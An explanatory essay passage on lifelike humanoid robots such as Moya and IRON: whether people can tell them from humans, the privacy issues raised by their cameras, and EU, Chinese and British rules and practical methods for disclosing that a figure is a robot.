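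However, the feeling seems to weaken with use. In *Persistence of the Uncanny Valley* (2015), Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues had people interact repeatedly with either an android or a more machine-like robot. Repeated interaction alone made both robots seem less eerie, whatever attitude the robot showed towards the person. The study was exploratory, and its few short meetings were too few to establish whether the unease eventually disappears. Familiarity might weaken attachment too. Phillips and de Visser suggest that people may see less of a mind in robots as the novelty wears off and they learn how the robots work.

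Eeriness would also be poor protection against attachment for the people who most need it. A visitor who dislikes Moya can walk away, but a care-home resident may have little choice about a robot that the management has bought. Older people may not be especially put off anyway. The Robot Report describes a study at the University of Jena in which 30 people aged around 70 and 30 aged around 20 watched videos of robots. The older group was far less hostile than developers had assumed, and liked the more humanlike robots better. The loneliest residents have the strongest motive to see Moya as a companion and to put up with a few uncomfortable meetings.

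DroidUp is working to remove the flaws that cause the unease, including Moya's squint and stiff walk, so nobody should rely on those flaws as a safeguard. Limits on what Moya may say about its feelings, and a plan for what happens when it is withdrawn, would protect people who have stopped finding it strange.

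## Telling a robot from a person in public

A care-home resident will usually know that Moya is a robot, but a traveller who passes it in a station may not have been told. Reviewers easily recognised Moya as a robot on video, but people in a crowd glimpse it from several metres away and have little reason to suspect that it is one. Experiments suggest that an android can pass for a person for a few seconds in those conditions, and perhaps longer if it stays seated and nobody speaks to it.

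### How long an android can pass

Hiroshi Ishiguro tested whether people could recognise an android at a glance, using Repliee, which was modelled on a Japanese newsreader. Scientific American's *Android Science* describes the experiment. A curtain opened for two seconds, and people had to name the colour of a cloth behind it, not knowing that Repliee was there too. 70% realised they had seen a robot when Repliee was motionless, but only 30% did when it made the tiny movements that people make without thinking.

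*Composition and Evaluation of the Humanlike Motions of an Android* (Noma, Saiwaki and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment in which people saw a still android, a moving one or a real person for one or two seconds, then said whether it was a human. Participants were looking for a colour, so the test is closer to a glance in a station than to a careful inspection. They judged the real person to be human most often and the still android least often. Eyelid movement did the most to make the android seem human, so natural blinking may be a simple way to make a robot more convincing.

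Ishiguro told Scientific American in the mid-2000s that people could mistake an android for a person for two or ten seconds, but not for a whole day. His later android Geminoid HI-1, a seated copy of himself, fits that estimate. Ishiguro and Nishio report in *Building artificial humans to understand humans* that most visitors at first thought someone was waiting there. They soon noticed that it was a robot and became nervous, but the nervousness faded once they were talking through it to a human operator. In a field study with HI-1, almost half of the people took it for a human.

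Ishiguro and Nishio also explain that their most convincing androids can't walk because the compressed air that moves their limbs almost silently requires a large compressor. Electric motors with gears sound robotic. Moya walks, but its motors click, so a traveller, at least in a quiet station, has a clue that Ishiguro's visitors lacked.

In a 2023 trial, Heisler and Becker-Asano put the android Andrea on a bench in the Mercedes-Benz Museum in Germany for six days without announcing it (*Conversations with Andrea*, 2025). They hid the compressor in a bus and the air tube under a false floor. Nine of the 44 visitors they interviewed said that Andrea had looked real at first. The interviewers asked visitors to describe the encounter, not whether Andrea had fooled them, so the true number may be higher. Even if the sample were random, nine out of 44 would be compatible with a share anywhere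 from about 11% to 34% of visitors.

Heisler and Becker-Asano also describe an earlier trial in an Austrian museum café, where HI-1 watched a laptop, looked up at passers-by or spoke for a remote operator. The more eye contact it made, the easier it was to recognise as a robot. Following people with its gaze may therefore reveal Moya as a robot sooner, even though DroidUp presents this as a humanlike feature.

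Studies of silicone masks help show how much the skin matters, because a person in a realistic mask has artificial skin but real eyes and a real body. In *Hyper-realistic Face Masks in a Live Passport-Checking Task* (2020), Robertson, Sanders and colleagues had 54 visitors to London's Science Museum check the passport of a masked man two metres away. They asked whether there was any other reason to refuse him entry, then offered a list of suspicions that included disguise. Finally, they explained that fraudsters use such masks and asked whether he was wearing one. In an earlier experiment they describe, only 6% of people who saw a mask wearer from five metres mentioned the mask before the researchers asked about it directly.

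In *More human than human*, Sanders, Ueda and colleagues (2019) showed participants pairs of photographs, one of a mask and one of a real face. Participants made fewer errors than the 50% expected from guessing, and fewer still with more time, but they made some mistakes even with unlimited time.

| What people saw | Viewing conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repliee, motionless | Two seconds | 30% did not realise it was a robot |
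| Repliee, moving slightly | Two seconds | 70% did not realise it was a robot |
| Andrea, seated in a museum | No time limit | At least 9 of 44 took it for real at first |
| Man in a silicone mask | Two metres, no time limit | 87% did not mention the mask unprompted |
| The same man, after a warning about masks | Two metres, no time limit | 10% said he was not wearing one |
| Photographs of a mask and a face | Half a second | 33% errors |
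| Photographs of a mask and a face | No time limit | 20% errors |

The mask results suggest that silicone can pass for skin at conversational distance. If so, DroidUp could probably fix Moya's "plasticky" look before it fixed the eyes and the walk. But a mask wearer has a real person's movement and gaze, so these error rates are far too high to use as estimates for an android. None of the tests involved an android walking through a crowd.

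Speech may also expose a robot. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,968 judgments of conversations involving nine AI systems that listen and reply aloud, and none of the systems passed for human. The finding dates from February 2026 and may not last, because voice systems improve quickly. It also doesn't apply when a remote human speaks through the robot, as Ishiguro did with HI-1.

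### IRON, the robot that people took for a woman

XPeng had the opposite problem, because people did not believe its robot was a robot. The carmaker unveiled IRON in Guangzhou on 5 November 2025. New Mobility News' *Xpeng cuts open Iron robot on stage* (2025) describes a tall, silver-skinned figure gliding across the stage while audience members murmured that it was a woman in a suit. Live Science attributes IRON's walk to a flexible spine, jointed limbs and artificial muscles.

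The suspicion that XPeng's IRON robot was a person became a top topic on Weibo, according to City News Service's *Too Human to Be a Robot*. The next morning XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, posted a video of IRON's lattice-like muscles, its shoulder and hand mechanisms, and the microphones in its head. That evening the company switched the robot on in front of an audience, cut open the covering of its leg to reveal the machinery, and had it walk with the leg exposed. He Xiaopeng said the robotics team had felt "quite wronged", according to Circuit Digest's *XPENG's Next-Gen IRON Humanoid Needed to Prove It Wasn't Human*.

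Some sceptics were still unconvinced and suggested that the suit contained a person with a prosthetic leg, according to Dao Insights' *Chinese company creates humanoid robot so lifelike*. Their objection is logically sound, because a mechanical leg rules out most people but not an amputee. But their explanation is very improbable, since XPeng would have had to find an amputee who could walk like a model and keep the secret. Opening the chest would have been a better demonstration, because a person could not have motors in place of lungs.

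TechRadar wrote that IRON's fall at a Shenzhen shopping complex in January dispelled the myth that a human was inside. A fall is weaker evidence than an opened leg because people fall too, although a performer would rarely topple face first while standing. The fall probably persuaded people because they expected a robot to fail that way.

The initial doubt was reasonable, because viewers knew that a person in a costume could walk smoothly and had seldom seen a robot do it. They also had reason to distrust videos. In *The Impact Of Humanoid Robots On Humanity*, Webster (2026) describes feeling disturbed by a clip of a very lifelike robot, then discovering that an actor had taken the robot's place while the presenter's back was turned.

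Expectations can also make people see a robot where there is none. In an experiment described in *How to distinguish lifelike robots from humans* (2015), participants saw a seated android and a seated person in the same outfit, and had five seconds to say which was human. The researchers then showed them two real people, and about half said they couldn't tell which one was the robot.

A label can have a similar effect. In *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), researchers showed some of their 204 participants a photograph of a human and told them it was an advanced humanoid robot. When asked for any concerns about the survey, nobody said they suspected the robot was human. All the participants had first watched a video of an unusually realistic robot head, which made the claim easier to believe.

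### Why most accusations would be wrong

As long as androids remain rare, even someone very good at spotting them would mostly accuse real people. If 10 of the 10,000 figures in a station were androids, an observer who spotted 95% of the androids and wrongly suspected 1% of the people would accuse about 100 people and only 9 or 10 androids.

androids spotted = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

people wrongly suspected = 0.01 × 9,990 = 99.9

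share of accusations that are right = 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 99.9) ≈ 9%

The observer makes about 109 accusations, and about 100 of them are against people. For half of the accusations to be correct, the observer could wrongly accuse no more than about one person in 1,050. If 1,000 of the 10,000 figures were androids, 91% of the same observer's accusations would be correct, with no improvement in the observer's ability to tell androids from people.

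A second check would help a lot if its errors were independent of those in the first. About nine androids and one person would then fail both checks, and 90% of the accusations would be right. In practice the errors would overlap, because someone with a stiff gait or a face that barely moves will look unusual every time. People with Parkinson's disease or facial paralysis would probably attract much of the suspicion. Making owners mark their robots is therefore fairer than expecting the public to pick them out.

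Few travellers would look that carefully anyway. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study of a robot in city streets, found that most passers-by walked past without noticing the robot. That robot didn't look human, and a well-dressed android could be even easier to miss.

### When confusion does harm

Mistaking an android for a person does little harm if the mistake ends before anyone acts on it. A traveller who nods to Moya loses nothing, and one who asks it which platform to use needs the answer to be correct more than they need it to come from a person.

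Mistaking Moya for a person matters more when someone relies on it to do what a person would do. A lost child might stand next to it, believing that an adult was looking after them. A passenger who felt faint might expect it to call for help. A bank customer might tell it about a debt, thinking it was a discreet receptionist and not realising that software was transcribing the conversation. The station or bank could reduce these risks by connecting the robot to human staff, whether or not people recognise it as a robot.

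Mistaking a person for a robot could be worse than the reverse. If androids became common, a passer-by might ignore someone slumped on a bench after a stroke, assuming they were a robot with a flat battery. That would be a more serious problem than ten people politely greeting a robot. These cases are hypothetical, but they show why the two kinds of error shouldn't count equally.

### Cameras behind the eyes

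A traveller who sees at once that Moya is a robot still can't tell whether its camera only guides its gaze or also stores pictures. The worries about surveillance and consent in the Fox News article therefore remain even when nobody mistakes Moya for a person.

Andrea also had cameras in its eyes. Its program searched the left camera's video for 18 points on visitors' bodies, then selected a nose and turned the neck to keep it in the centre of the picture. Heisler and Becker-Asano saved no video or audio, so an android evidently doesn't need to store anyone's face to make eye contact. But they did save the text of 4,436 requests, which the system answered using ChatGPT, an online service. Visitors couldn't have told by looking at Andrea that their requests were saved or that an online service was used to answer them.

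Circuit Digest reports that XPeng has adopted a rule that private data does not leave its IRON robot. This would reduce the risk of a leak from a company server, but IRON could still keep images in its own memory, and a passer-by cannot check whether XPeng follows the rule.

It is easier to get consent for a conversation than for filming in a busy hall. Museum visitors at least had to choose to press and hold a button before Andrea listened to them. Someone hurrying to a train can't agree to be filmed by a robot they haven't noticed. A sign at the entrance informs those who read it, but a commuter who objects may have no other station to use.

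Refusal is even harder when the robot has official duties. TechRadar reported that UBTECH had won a contract to post humanoid robots at a border crossing between China and Vietnam, where they would guide travellers and carry out inspections. A traveller there can hardly walk away from the camera, so the operator should collect as little data as possible, for example by deleting each image as soon as the software has worked out where the robot should look.

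People may also behave differently near a robot they do not want to use. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) cites earlier field studies in which many people deliberately ignored a robotic rubbish bin to keep it away, while others called it over, told it to leave or tried to tempt it with rubbish. In the study of a robot in city streets, people who noticed it often stared as they walked on, and a few took photographs.

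None of these robots looked human, so the studies can't show what Moya's face would add. People might stand up straighter or lower their voices because they feel watched, as they might near a guard. Or they might relax once they decided Moya was only a machine, and say more than they would in front of a guard. That would be more useful to a company that wanted to collect data.

### Rules in the European Union

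Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains the most direct legal duty of disclosure. Its first paragraph requires providers to design AI systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The duty doesn't apply where this is obvious to someone who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", given the circumstances and context. People must get the information clearly and no later than the first interaction.

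According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), Article 50 applies whether or not a system counts as high-risk, and national authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that COBALT dates to 27 July 2026, postponed some of the Act's other deadlines. Ropes & Gray say it left Article 50 largely unchanged.

The change that did affect Article 50 concerns marks that only machines can read. Providers of systems that generate synthetic sound, images, video or text must mark the output in this way. Those with systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, a deadline that has just passed (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The duty may well cover a robot's synthetic voice, but the mark does not help a traveller listening to that voice.

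If Moya were sold in the EU, DroidUp could argue that it is obviously a robot and cite its own reviewers as evidence. This argument would probably succeed for an adult standing a metre away in good light. It is less convincing in a care home, since under the preamble to the EU AI Act, providers should take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. The argument also weakens as the product improves, because a company can't easily advertise an android as lifelike while maintaining that everyone can tell it is a robot.

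The duty is also limited to people who interact with the system, so it probably doesn't cover someone who sees Moya across a hall and mistakes it for a human guard.

Another part of Article 50 could apply to Moya even if nobody mistook it for a person. Anyone who uses an AI system to recognise emotions must inform the people exposed to it. If Moya's software infers from a visitor's face or voice that they are sad, the museum has to tell visitors that it infers emotions. The Act also bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and this ban would restrict what Moya could do in a classroom.

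The EU's older data-protection rules matter more for the cameras, and the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves those rules in force. A station that films identifiable people therefore needs a legal basis and has to inform them. Consent is only one possible basis, so the filming can be lawful even if passers-by have not agreed to it.

### Rules in China and the British principles

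China's main rules on humanlike AI focus more on dependence. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other bodies issued interim measures on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The measures cover services offered to the Chinese public that simulate a natural person's personality and ways of thinking. Just Security calls them an attempt to regulate attachment directly and nationwide.

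Xinhua (2026) reports that the rules require providers to detect emotional distress, step in during a crisis, limit excessive use and give users full control over their personal data. The rules apply to "sustained emotional interaction" through text, images, audio or video, but not to customer service, work assistance, education or scientific research.

That definition doesn't require a screen, and a robot's speech is audio, so a Moya that keeps a lonely person company every evening is probably covered, although touch and warmth are not on the list. A Moya that gives directions is probably excluded as customer service. The rules could therefore apply to a robot in a care home's lounge but not to the same robot at the reception desk. A regulator would also have to decide whether a robot sold to one care home counts as a service offered to the public. The industry ministry's December standard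 would leave less doubt because it addresses humanoid robots directly, but it is still a draft.

China's older Personal Information Protection Law also bears on the cameras. It allows image-collecting equipment in public places only where public security requires it, with conspicuous signs, and restricts other uses of the images unless people separately consent. The law fits fixed cameras better, and it is unclear how it applies to a walking guide. Greeting people is hard to justify as public security, so DroidUp would be safer if Moya stored no images in a station.

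The British principles are older and have no legal force. A group of specialists in technology, law, the arts and social science drafted them in September 2010, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues formally published them in *Principles of robotics* (2017). Under the fourth principle, designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent. The drafters found this principle the hardest to phrase. They accepted that a robot might give an impression of intelligence, as long as anyone who owned it or interacted with it could find out what it really was.

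This principle doesn't forbid giving a robot a human face. The drafters worried that a manufacturer might tell an attached owner that a robot had needs, and charge for meeting them. They also suggested visible barcodes and a public register of what each robot does and who is responsible for it, like the register of cars. British Standard BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots, incorporates the principles, but that doesn't make them binding.

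The register would be more useful for Moya than a statement that it is a machine. Someone who scanned a code on the robot's jacket could learn who operates it, whether it keeps images and where to complain. The AI Act's duty to disclose that a system is AI doesn't cover any of this information.

### Labels, spoken notices and visible machinery

A label is the cheapest form of disclosure. It works without a conversation, can carry a barcode, and can warn people about the camera. But they have to be close enough to read it. Someone with normal eyesight can just make out a letter that spans five arcminutes, or a twelfth of a degree, so at a distance d the smallest readable letter has a height of

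d × tan(5′) ≈ 0.00145d

A name badge with letters 5 millimetres high is unreadable beyond about 3.4 metres. At 20 metres, the letters would have to be at least 29 millimetres high, and two or three times that height to be read comfortably. A coloured band or a standard symbol would be easier to see, but people would have to learn what it meant. Labels are also easy to remove or to put on a human performer, and photographs of people described as robots suggest that viewers might believe a false label.

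A spoken notice reaches people who can't see or read a label, just as they start to rely on the robot. Moya could open with "I'm a robot, and I don't store your picture", if that were true. It could repeat the notice for someone with dementia who had forgotten it, although constant repetition might upset them. People may miss the words in a noisy station, and those who are deaf or speak another language need something else. Passers-by who never talk to Moya wouldn't learn about the camera from a spoken notice.

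People can recognize visible machinery, such as a bare metal forearm or an open panel at the back of the head, without reading anything or sharing a language. It is also recognizable from farther away than a badge and harder to remove. If most androids had it, fewer people would be wrongly accused of being robots, because observers could look for machinery instead of judging faces.

A visible metal forearm would identify Moya as a robot, but it would mainly disadvantage DroidUp, which sells Moya on its resemblance to a person. Metal next to realistic skin is also a perceptual mismatch, which could make the robot eerier. A fully mechanical appearance would avoid that mismatch, but some people find a blank robot face disturbing too. It also wouldn't convince everyone that they were looking at a robot, since people thought a woman was inside IRON even though it looked like one.

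Visible machinery is the best way to keep people from mistaking a robot that walks around a station for a person, because they can see it before they approach. A spoken notice is more useful at a reception desk, where nearly everyone who meets the robot talks to it. Neither shows what the camera does, so both places would also need a label with letters large enough to read before entering the camera's view.
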